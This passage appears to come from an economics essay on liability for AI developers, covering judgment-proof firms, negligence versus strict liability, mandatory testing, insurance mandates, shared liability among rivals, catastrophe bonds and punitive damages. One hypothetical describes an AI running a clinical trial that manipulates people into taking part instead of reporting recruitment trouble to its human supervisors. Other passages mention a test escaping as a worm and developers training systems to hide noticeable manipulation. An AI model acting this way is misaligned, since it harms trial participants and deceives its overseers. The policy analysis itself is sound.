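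Gans (2024) puts the fall at 35% in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and cites it as a warning that uncertainty over regulation could hold back AI. The fall is weak evidence against full liability, though, because DuPont spent its money on lawyers, not on compensation for harm it had caused. Legal fees can lead a company to abandon a product even if courts always reach the right verdict. Viscusi gives the example of G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over a contraceptive with annual sales of $11 million, and then discontinued it.

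The implant case is more useful for showing how AI developers might protect themselves. Galasso and Luo expect similar withdrawals where a large company supplies many small firms that could go bankrupt, and they name AI as a likely setting. A developer that feared malpractice suits could refuse to serve medical start-ups and keep the rest of its business. But DuPont did not help design the jaw implant, whereas an AI developer decides how its model is trained and can test how it answers medical questions. Making the developer pay can therefore improve safety in a way that suing DuPont could not. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials, but only those that took no part in designing, testing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered within about five years.

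Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves have had narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new products in the same category. Its patenting and its applications in other categories did not fall, and new products returned after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, so some of the reduction in new products may have been beneficial.

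Direct evidence about AI companies is hard to find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance and liability for the most advanced AI developers, draws on research into other industries. It reports the same mixed pattern for innovation and notes that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety.

### When Congress reduced liability

Opponents of broad AI liability often point to industries that Congress has protected. Hyperdimensional lists Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers among innovations that benefited from limits on liability. But these examples are all successes, and medical device companies do a great deal of research even though they face many lawsuits.

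American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1979 and only 1,300 in 1993, according to the aviation news service AIN (2024), and many in the industry blamed lawsuits over decades-old planes. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Production recovered, and congressional auditors called the Act the "most significant contributor" to the recovery, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*.

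The Act also seems to have made flying safer. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study how accidents changed when manufacturers stopped being liable. According to an extract in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, largely because owners flew somewhat less and changed the kind of flying they did. Owners had more reason to be careful because they were less likely to get compensation from the manufacturer.

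This result applies to AI only where the customer controls much of the risk, as a pilot does. AVweb's *GARA* notes that Congress still lets people on the ground sue the manufacturer of an old plane, as well as victims of accidents where the manufacturer concealed a defect from the regulator. An 18-year limit would also do little for AI developers, because they replace their models far more often than pilots replace their planes.

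The argument for reducing liability applies better to vaccines, because a vaccinated person also protects others who pay the manufacturer nothing. Henry and colleagues note that lawsuits led companies to withdraw several vaccines in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited manufacturers' liability and set up a scheme to compensate injured people without proof of fault. The evidence on how the Act affected innovation is indirect. Galasso and Luo cite Finkelstein's finding that three policies designed to increase the use of existing vaccines led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. This suggests that manufacturers respond strongly to a larger market, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lower liability.

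Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose something similar for AI. Liability law would take account of AI's social usefulness, and a fund, paid for at least partly by the industry, would compensate victims who have little chance of winning in court. Such a fund could compensate people whom an open-weight developer could never pay. But if every developer contributed the same amount, none would save money by making its own system safer. To preserve the financial incentive for safety, the fund would have to charge more for riskier systems, which would require estimating each system's risk before any harm occurred.

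## Harms larger than the developer's assets

A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000. Liability therefore gives him no more reason to prevent that accident than one that causes $30,000 of damage. Shavell (1986) uses this example in *The Judgment Proof Problem* to explain why liability works poorly on people and companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause.

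Companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities that they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility stands to lose only its $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

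### Too little care, too much activity

Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm and y the company's assets. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h. A strictly liable company with assets below h instead minimises x + p(x)y, if it cares only about its average profit. Shavell proves that companies with fewer assets take less care, and that those with very few take none.

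In the earlier example, a 3 million dollar test halves a 10% chance of harm. The test is worth its cost to a strictly liable developer only if the developer has at least 60 million dollars in assets.

Under negligence, assets of 30 million are enough to make testing worthwhile for the developer. A developer that runs the test owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so testing saves it the entire loss it would otherwise expect, which is 10% of its assets. Summers (1983) analysed this advantage of negligence in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell later proved it in a more general model.

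A negligence rule still doesn't stop a careful developer from releasing a system that isn't worth the risk. The table uses the earlier system, which is worth 7 million dollars to its developer and nothing to anyone else. Releasing it would leave society 3 million dollars worse off without the test and 1 million worse off with it, so the developer should not release it.

| Developer's assets, in millions of dollars | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
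|---|---|---|
| 20 | Releases untested (society loses 3) | Releases untested (society loses 3) |
| 40 | Releases untested (society loses 3) | Releases after testing (society loses 1) |
| 70 | Releases after testing (society loses 1) | Releases after testing (society loses 1) |
| 100 | Holds the system back | Releases after testing (society loses 1) |

Strict liability gives the best result only when the developer is rich enough. When the developer has assets of 40 million, negligence does better, which weakens the usual case for applying strict liability to very dangerous activities. But negligence's advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions the developer should have taken, and it disappears if the developer has very little money compared with the harm.

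Strict liability has another weakness when the developer can affect the size of an accident as well as its probability. For example, a developer with $1 billion in assets could install a shutdown system that would limit a disaster to $2 billion of damage instead of $10 billion. It would go bankrupt in either case, so the system would save it no money. Under negligence, the developer would have a reason to install the system if courts treated leaving it out as careless, because installing it would mean owing nothing after an accident.

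Higher damages awards don't make up for a developer's lack of money. *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment‐Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2008) shows that defendants who can't pay and defendants whom victims can't find face different incentives, though economists have often treated them as the same problem. If victims succeed in only half of all cases, a court can compensate by doubling the award, provided the developer can pay it. A developer with exactly 100 million dollars can pay for a 100-million-dollar harm once but not twice. Whether or not the court doubled the award, the developer would expect the test to save it 2.5 million dollars, which is less than the test costs, so it would skip the test. Punitive damages therefore work only if the developer's assets exceed the harm.

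### When the developer can lose only its revenue

Under the revenue cap in the January 2024 model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer pays the smaller of the harm to households (Nφ²μ²) and its revenue (uμ²) in each period.

As before, there are 99 households and u = 100. The algorithm has a 10% chance of being harmful, with φ² = 20, and is otherwise harmless. If it is harmful, households lose 1,980 per unit of μ², but the developer pays only its revenue of 100. It also suffers its own share of the harm, which is 20. The table shows what happens if the developer sells the algorithm to everyone immediately.

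| Gain per unit of μ² | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100 | −1,900 | −100 |
| Developer with no liability | 100 | 80 | 98 |
| Developer with liability up to its revenue | 100 | −20 | 88 |
| Developer with full liability | 100 | −1,900 | −100 |

The developer releases the algorithm because it expects to gain 88, even though society expects to lose 100. The expected harm to households is 198, but limited liability reduces the developer's expected gain by only 10.

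Limited liability works in the second period, when everyone knows how harmful the algorithm is. A developer with no liability would keep selling the harmful version, because it would still gain 80. With liability up to its revenue, it would lose 20, so it would withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this holds generally (Proposition 8). The limit matters only when the harm to households exceeds the developer's revenue. In those cases withdrawing the algorithm is socially optimal, and the prospect of losing all its revenue is enough to make the developer do so.

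In the first period, the developer keeps its revenue if the algorithm turns out to be harmless, but other people bear most of the loss if it turns out to be harmful. The limit on liability also distorts the choice of what to build, since the developer designs the algorithm partly for this period.

### Adding a mandatory test

Mandatory beta testing, the remedy in the January 2024 paper, works because the developer knows the harm by full release. Limited liability is then enough to make the developer choose correctly.

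Suppose the second period counts for 70% of the total, as in the paper's numerical example, and ignore the cost of development. The algorithm has a 90% chance of passing the test and then bringing a gain of 100, so the second period is worth an average of 90 to both the developer and society. Testing gives each of them 70% of this, or 63. If the developer instead releases the algorithm immediately, it also gets 30% of its first-period gain of 88, for a total of 89.4. Society bears 30% of a first-period loss of 100, which reduces its total from 63 to 33. The developer would therefore never choose the test under limited liability, although testing would leave society better off by 30.

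With the test, the developer also chooses the socially best novelty, provided testing is worthwhile for society (Proposition 9). It gets almost nothing from the first period, and its expected gain from the second equals society's. The next table gives Guerreiro and colleagues' results for each combination of rules.

| Who decides on testing, and which choice | No liability | Liability up to revenue | Full liability |
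|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer decides** | | | |
| Novelty | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Testing or immediate release | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Release in the second period | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Testing is mandatory** | | | |
| Novelty | Wrong | Right if testing is worthwhile | Right if testing is worthwhile |
| Testing or immediate release | Right if testing is worthwhile | Right if testing is worthwhile | Right if testing is worthwhile |
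| Release in the second period | Wrong | Right | Right |

Mandatory testing wastes time when an algorithm is safe enough to release immediately. If the harmful version in the example had a φ² of 5 instead of 20, society would expect to gain 50 per unit of μ² from immediate release. A mandatory test would delay release by one period, which would lose 15 of that gain if the first period counts for 30% of the total, or 2.5 if it counts for 5%.

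Guerreiro and colleagues consider this drawback small, because a test usually takes up little of an algorithm's useful life. Their argument is less convincing for AI models that developers replace often, because a three-month test would take up a quarter of the life of a model that is used for a year.

A regulator could avoid the waste by requiring tests only for algorithms that need them. But developers would then choose the wrong level of novelty for the algorithms they could release untested, because limited liability would still protect them from paying for part of the harm in the first period.

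The remedy also works only if the test is safe. In the model, harm rises with the number of users, so a test on a tiny group causes almost no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a system that might mislead voters, but not for one that could write a computer worm and let it escape during the test. A developer that can't pay for a major accident has too little reason to contain such a test properly.

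Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In the 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before a wider release.

### When a test leaves some doubt

The May 2026 version of the paper has a less hopeful result. Developers who pay for harm after it happens, and only up to their revenue, can make the wrong decision in both periods, even when they agree with society about the risks.

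This is because, in the newer model, a test reduces uncertainty about the harm without removing it, so full release in the second period is also risky. Guerreiro and colleagues had already dropped the earlier assumption that a test reveals the harm exactly by September 2024.

Suppose a test of the algorithm in the example lowers the estimated chance that it is harmful from 10% to 6%. Society would still expect to lose 20 from releasing it, since it would gain 100 with a probability of 94% and lose 1,900 with a probability of 6%. The developer would lose only 20 if the algorithm is harmful. It therefore expects to gain 92.8 and releases the algorithm. Society should accept a risk of at most 5%, but the developer would accept a risk of up to about 83%.

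In general, the developer's expected gain per user exceeds society's by E[max(Nφ² − p, 0)], the average amount by which the harm exceeds the developer's revenue, where p is the price of a licence. In the example, the harm exceeds revenue by 1,880 with a probability of 6%. The average is therefore 112.8, which equals the difference between the developer's gain of 92.8 and society's of −20. If a test showed conclusively how harmful the algorithm was, this gap would not matter, because it would arise only when the developer also wanted to withdraw the algorithm.

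The newer assumption is more realistic. A test with a few thousand people can't show what happens to an election when most voters use the same system, and some harms take years to appear. Testing is still useful, but under limited liability someone other than the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the 2026 version, the regulator does.

### How large a disaster a developer could pay for

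Limiting a developer's losses to one period's revenue is a simplification, because a real company can also lose its savings, buildings, computers, and whatever its owners could raise by selling it. But even a very rich developer would be judgment-proof against the worst disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares AI risks with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He argues that an AI system could help someone attack infrastructure or release a virus with even worse results, and that no AI company could pay for damage on this scale by itself.

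The next table shows how much of each loss victims could recover from developers of different sizes if they took everything the developer had.

| Developer's assets | Share of a loss the size of Katrina | Share of a loss the size of Covid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion dollars | 8% | 0.06% |
| 100 billion dollars | 80% | 0.6% |
| 1 trillion dollars | 100% | 6% |

A developer with 100 billion dollars would therefore have a strong financial reason to prevent a disaster like Katrina, but a weak one to prevent another Covid. If a safety measure cut the chance of a pandemic that size from 1% to 0.5%, it would save society 80 billion dollars on average but the developer only 500 million, so the developer would refuse to pay 1 billion for it.

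The actual shares would probably be lower than those in the table. Much of an AI company's value comes from the future sales that investors expect, and a disaster could drive customers away just as the victims sued. Victims would also have to share what was left with banks and other creditors.

Large companies have failed to pay in full for damage they caused. Under the US Superfund law, the federal government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

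Small developers become judgment-proof at much lower levels of harm. A start-up with 5 million dollars can't pay for even one medical error that leaves a patient needing 10 million dollars of lifelong care. If the start-up built its product on a large company's model, the victim may be able to collect from that company, but only if the law makes it liable too.

### Extinction

Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. Larger assets or insurance would make liability more effective against a disaster like Covid, but not against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The damages a developer expects to pay therefore rise with the size of the disaster only until they equal the developer's assets, and they fall to zero if nobody survives.

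Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, because developers that expect to pay for smaller accidents may improve their security or learn to control their systems better. But liability gives them no financial reason to take precautions that work only against extinction. A developer with 10 million dollars to spend on safety might have to choose between a measure that prevents 20 million dollars of ordinary claims and one that halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Only the first would reduce the damages it expects to pay, although the second is worth far more to society.

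### How companies behave when they have less to lose

Economists have studied how industrial companies respond when courts change what they can lose, though there is no comparable record for AI developers. Akey and Appel used *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a US Supreme Court decision about Superfund. A parent company isn't normally responsible for a subsidiary's debts. Before the decision, however, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable for a subsidiary's toxic site if the parent had controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had operated the facility itself.

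The decision gave parent companies new protection in the parts of the country where courts had applied the broader rules. It changed little elsewhere, because courts there already used a narrow rule. Akey and Appel compared pollution in the two areas, using data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a change in one company's fortunes or in demand for one chemical is unlikely to explain the results.

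Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, by 15–17%. Investors seem to have thought parents would benefit, since shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% more than expected around the time of the oral arguments in the case.

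The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory predicts, because a parent's protection has no value if the subsidiary can pay for the whole clean-up. Plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities also drove the increase. One explanation is that these companies needed cash immediately and saved it by spending less on preventing pollution.

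Akey and Appel found evidence of only one of Shavell's two mistakes, too little care. They found no measurable change in the plants' production or employment, perhaps because clean-up and prevention often cost the same however much a plant produces. An AI developer could respond differently, since the risk comes from releasing a system at all.

The decision removed only an extra source of payment, and the subsidiaries themselves were still liable. This may help explain why the rise was only 5–9%, even though the damage can cost billions. The study is good evidence that companies take less care in response to such limits on liability, but it doesn't show how much less care an AI developer would take when facing a disaster whose damage is a hundred times its assets.

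A later decision, *Apex Oil* (2008), had the opposite effect. It made it harder for companies to escape some environmental liabilities through bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), pollution then fell among companies that were close to bankruptcy and released the chemicals covered by the decision. Lenders had a new reason to press these companies to pollute less. This suggests that liability can influence even a company with little left to lose, if its lenders also stand to lose money.

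Companies can also arrange their business so that the party facing the lawsuit has few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, such as dangerous substances at work. The damages are large, and the delay gives companies time to find ways to avoid paying them. A large company can hand the dangerous stage of production to a small one, which may be out of business or have no money by the time its workers fall ill.

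Ringleb and Wiggins tested this idea with data on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislatures were expanding liability. In a related book chapter, they link the change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They conclude that companies may be shedding dangerous work on a significant scale.

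Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* examines American states that imposed strict liability for toxic pollution. It finds that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe overall, but that the effects varied with firm size. Small firms, which were partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, although their number had not necessarily grown. The arrival of small firms after liability increases is weaker evidence. It doesn't show that large firms sent them the dangerous work, and higher liability could attract new firms for ordinary market reasons even if every firm could pay its debts.

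An AI developer could shed risk more easily than a chemical company, because it wouldn't have to sell a factory. It could license its model to a small, thinly funded company that offered the most dangerous applications, and collect fees until something went wrong. If the law held only the company deploying the model liable, victims of a disaster could take that company's assets but not the developer's.

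## Making developers pay for disasters they could not afford

A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $100 million. A developer with $100 billion in assets bears only $10 million of that, because it can't lose more than it has. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make such a developer bear more of the remaining $90 million before a disaster happens.

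### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has to charge enough to cover the payouts it expects, so an insured developer pays for its risk in advance through the premium. The earlier developer has only $20 million in assets, so it skips a $3 million test that would halve a 10% chance of a $100 million accident. Suppose the law requires it to buy $100 million of cover. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $10 million without the test and $5 million with it, so the developer would run the test. It would also hold back a system worth only $7 million, because the test and the premium together would cost $8 million.

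The developer wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. It has only $20 million to lose, so most of the premium would pay to protect other people.

The insurer also has to know whether the developer ran the test. If it can't tell, and charges the same premium either way, the developer saves nothing by testing. A developer with $70 million would have run the test without insurance, but now skips it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Compulsory insurance can therefore make accidents either more or less likely.

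*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, collects evidence that insurance sometimes reduces harm and sometimes does not. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, but insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have increased it. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who conceal damning information about customers' mistakes, which lowers liability without making anyone safer.

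Trout argues that insurers work to prevent losses when doing so saves them money. Insurance staff told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. With minor risks, an insurer can sell cheap policies and learn from the claims what it should have charged. But a single catastrophe could ruin an insurer, so it has to study catastrophic risks before it covers them. Specialised insurers tend to do this best, especially mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. A sole insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research, because it has no competitors who could use the results to undercut it.

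Trout prefers strict liability for a related reason. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company against the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping everyone's standards low.

He expects a broad insurance mandate for AI to achieve almost nothing. It would require many developers and deployers to carry perhaps $100 million of cover each, but insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. He prefers a mandate that applies only to the few most advanced developers and only to named catastrophes. It would require at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer and would forbid captives.

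Few insurers would offer this cover willingly. After talking to insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6–10% of the cover for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to force insurers into a pool if the developers don't.

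Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the harm AI has done so far, such as copyright violations and false statements. But Trout reports that more insurers are writing AI exclusions, and that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, planned new ones for generative AI. Disasters already fall largely outside ordinary policies, which almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurance mandate that let insurers keep these exclusions would raise premiums for everyday mistakes without giving developers any more incentive to prevent a disaster.

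The usual objection is that nobody can price a disaster that has never happened. AI failures may also be correlated, because millions of customers use the same model. An insurer then can't offset one customer's bad year with another's good one. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) opposes making AI financial advisers pay for their clients' market losses because such losses are "systematic, correlated, and uninsurable".

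Trout replies that insurers have coped fairly well with rare dangers they knew about, including nuclear accidents and, in life insurance, pandemics. They failed when they overlooked a danger, as with terrorism before September 2001 and business closures during Covid. He points out that governments didn't foresee these either, and suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. This is a fair defence of insurers compared with regulators, but it doesn't show that an AI premium would be accurate. A developer's incentive to take care depends on how much its premium falls when it becomes safer. A very high premium that hardly changes would only discourage the developer from operating.

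The size of the available cover is a harder limit. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which in the trillion-dollar example would raise the developer's expected cost only from $10 million to $12 million. He also found that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion themselves, so he abandoned his earlier view that lack of assets was the main reason to insure AI developers. He now puts more weight on overconfident founders, the race for customers, and safety research that competitors can copy. Insurance works well for a start-up that could cause a billion-dollar accident, but it adds little to what a rich company expects to pay for a much larger one.

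### Copying nuclear power

No insurer would cover a nuclear power station in the industry's early days. The American government responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator now has to buy a first layer of cover from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more than the first layer covers, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute to a second layer, up to a cap on total liability.

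Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to insure against this liability. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer.

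The nuclear industry's experience with inspections is encouraging. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect power stations, and their findings affect the premium. Utilities that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

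AI insurers would find inspection harder than nuclear insurers do. Engineers know what makes a reactor safe, but even a model's developer may not know what the model can do. Inspection also can't protect anyone once copies of a model are outside the developer's control.

Exclusive liability makes insurance cheaper because several companies don't have to insure against the same accident. But it also removes deployers' financial reason to be careful, as it did for the doctor in De Chiara and colleagues' model. Trout responds that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous.

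The cap is more controversial because it seems to encourage carelessness. Trout replies that every company's liability is already limited by its assets, so a cap above that level, backed by compulsory insurance, would increase what the developer expects to pay. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to more care, because developers would already have taken all the useful precautions and more liability would only make them scale back their activity.

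It can be right to make developers do less, though. With a cap of $200 billion, the developer in the example would face an expected cost of $20 million, so it would release a system worth $50 million to it even though the expected loss to society is $100 million.

Cover of $200 billion is also ten times what Trout later estimated commercial insurers could provide. He proposes that the government insure the rest and charge premiums based on risk. The government could charge premiums even for the risk of extinction, although it would never have to pay a claim for that. Trout accepts that such premiums amount to a Pigouvian tax, so the government would have to estimate the odds of disaster in advance.

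### Making rivals share the bill

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if one of the leading AI companies caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for it, the others would have to pay the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer.

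Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. Victims could now collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The industry's expected cost rises from $10 million to $50 million, half of society's expected loss of $100 million.

But the risky developer's own expected cost is still $10 million, because it loses everything it has in either case. The extra $40 million falls on its four rivals. Suppose a $15 million precaution would halve the risk. The risky developer would save only $5 million, so it would refuse to pay for the precaution. Its rivals would save $20 million between them, so together they would gain by paying for it or insisting on it. But each would save only $5 million and would prefer the others to bear the cost.

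The approach therefore depends on whether competitors can monitor and influence one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. They might also form mutual insurers, as many of the largest American law firms have done though they compete. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Developers would also have to show rivals enough of their work to reveal its dangers, which they may resist if the information would help those rivals catch up.

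The formula for dividing the bill could give each developer a direct reason to be safer if it charged safer developers less. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI, but these measure a company's size better than its caution. A developer that ran an extra safety test would still owe the same amount when a rival caused a disaster.

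One worry is moral hazard, since each developer knows that its rivals will pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He adds that insolvency already leaves victims to bear part of the loss. Rivals can prevent recklessness better than victims can, and the more reckless they expect a company to be, the more reason they have to restrain it.

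This is a good answer for a company that would go bankrupt anyway. It is weaker if the law lets the company survive. Friedman thinks that might sometimes be wise, for instance if the company was close to an important safety breakthrough. He suggests that its rivals' contributions could then be loans that the company had to repay.

The scheme also has no effect unless courts hold the first company liable. And a disaster that bankrupted one AI company could reduce the value of all the others, leaving each with less than $100 billion when they had to pay.

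### Catastrophe bonds

Insurance companies already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes an AI version. The developer sets up a separate company, and investors deposit money in it. The developer pays them a yearly return, known as a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their deposit, which goes towards the damage. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

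Because the money is already set aside, victims can be paid even if the developer or an insurer goes bankrupt. To reward safety, the coupon would depend partly on an independent score of each developer's precautions. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar instrument for present-day systems that behave unpredictably. Investors' returns would rise with the system's risk, so developers of riskier systems would pay more to raise money.

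The AI Frontiers proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money each year and, because the risk is so uncertain, would demand a further four to six times that amount. The coupon would then be 10–14% of the deposit. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350–500 million of cover, which is at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion disaster. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would be at most 0.5% of such a disaster.

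A bond this small could still affect a developer's behaviour if the coupon depended heavily on its safety score. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better score lowered its coupon from 14% to 10%. That would pay for some testing, but for little of the work that might be needed to prevent a disaster causing ten thousand times as much damage as the bond covers.

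Someone also has to define what counts as a disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court award is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, is quicker but may miss real disasters or count harmless incidents. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but each developer then bears less of the cost of its own carelessness.

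Investors may not want these bonds. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall at the same time as the bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It also argues that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. That may be true, but investors also avoid bonds when they can't assess the risk.

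### Charging for the warning accident

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes Weil's proposal for cases where an AI system does harm that its developer can pay for, but the accident could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe, even though it didn't happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a drug with dangerous side effects struggles to recruit people honestly. Instead of reporting this to its human supervisors, it manipulates people into taking part. Only the people in the trial may suffer, but a system that behaves this way could do far more damage in a more powerful position.

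Let p be the chance of the disaster, H the harm it would do and q the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger. To make the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm, the extra award D must satisfy qD = pH, so D = pH/q. In the example, pH is $100 million. If the chance of the smaller accident is 1 in 100, the extra award must be $10 billion.

A developer with $100 billion or even a little over $10 billion could pay this, although neither could pay for the disaster itself. The table shows the extra damages that developers of different sizes would expect to pay, excluding compensation for the smaller accident. The last row shows ordinary liability for the disaster.

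| When the developer pays | Award needed | Expected payment with assets of $1 billion | With $10 billion | With $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a warning with a 1 in 10 chance | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| After a warning with a 1 in 100 chance | $10 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| After a warning with a 1 in 1,000 chance | $100 billion | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
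| Only after the disaster (1 in 10,000) | $1 trillion | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |

The proposal works well when warnings are much more common than disasters. If the disaster is likely to come without warning, the proposal is little better than ordinary liability.

Compulsory insurance could help a small developer pay. A $10 billion award is below Trout's $20 billion limit but far above the $500 million at which he expects insurers to refuse coverage. Some American states also forbid insurance against punitive damages. The law on punitive damages would have to change too. Florida, for example, limits them to three times compensatory damages, so a $10 billion award would be possible only if the warning accident had caused at least $3.3 billion of damage.

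Courts would also have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened. If the true chance was 1 in 10,000 but a jury put it at 1 in 1,000, it would award $100 billion instead of $10 billion. The hindsight experiments that Viscusi describes suggest that juries would often overestimate the odds. But a court would have a real accident to study, unlike a regulator deciding before release. Courts also err under present law, because they never award anything for the risk of disaster.

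More troublingly, developers might learn to prevent the warnings but not the disaster. Suppose a developer trained its system to avoid the kind of manipulation that people notice. If this cut the chance of a warning from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the developer would save $90 million in expected awards, even if the disaster was as likely as before. A court that understood this could raise the award from $10 billion to $100 billion, but then only the richest developers could pay it.

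Larger awards would also strengthen developers' existing reasons not to investigate their own risks. Given the limits of liability, Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly.

Weil's method can charge a developer for the risk of extinction because the developer pays while there are still people to collect. But the awards soon become impossible to pay. Suppose a system has a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people, and a court values each life at only $1 million. The expected harm is $8 billion. To make the developer's expected payment match that harm, a court would have to award $800 billion for a warning incident that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening.

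### Charging more for ordinary accidents

A simpler method is to raise damages for all of an AI system's ordinary accidents, whether or not they reveal a larger danger. Chen and Hua study this in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024; later version in The Economic Journal, 2026) for products that people and AI control together, such as self-driving cars. Either the AI or the user can cause an ordinary accident, and the AI adds a risk of extreme harm.

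A company that doesn't pay for this extreme risk has too strong an incentive to replace people with AI. Suppose a carmaker can hand another million trips to its AI. The change is worth $5 million, but it adds $3 million of expected harm from ordinary crashes and $4 million from an extreme event, such as a faulty update that disables every car at once. Society would lose $2 million. If the carmaker pays only for ordinary crashes, it gains $2 million and hands over the trips.

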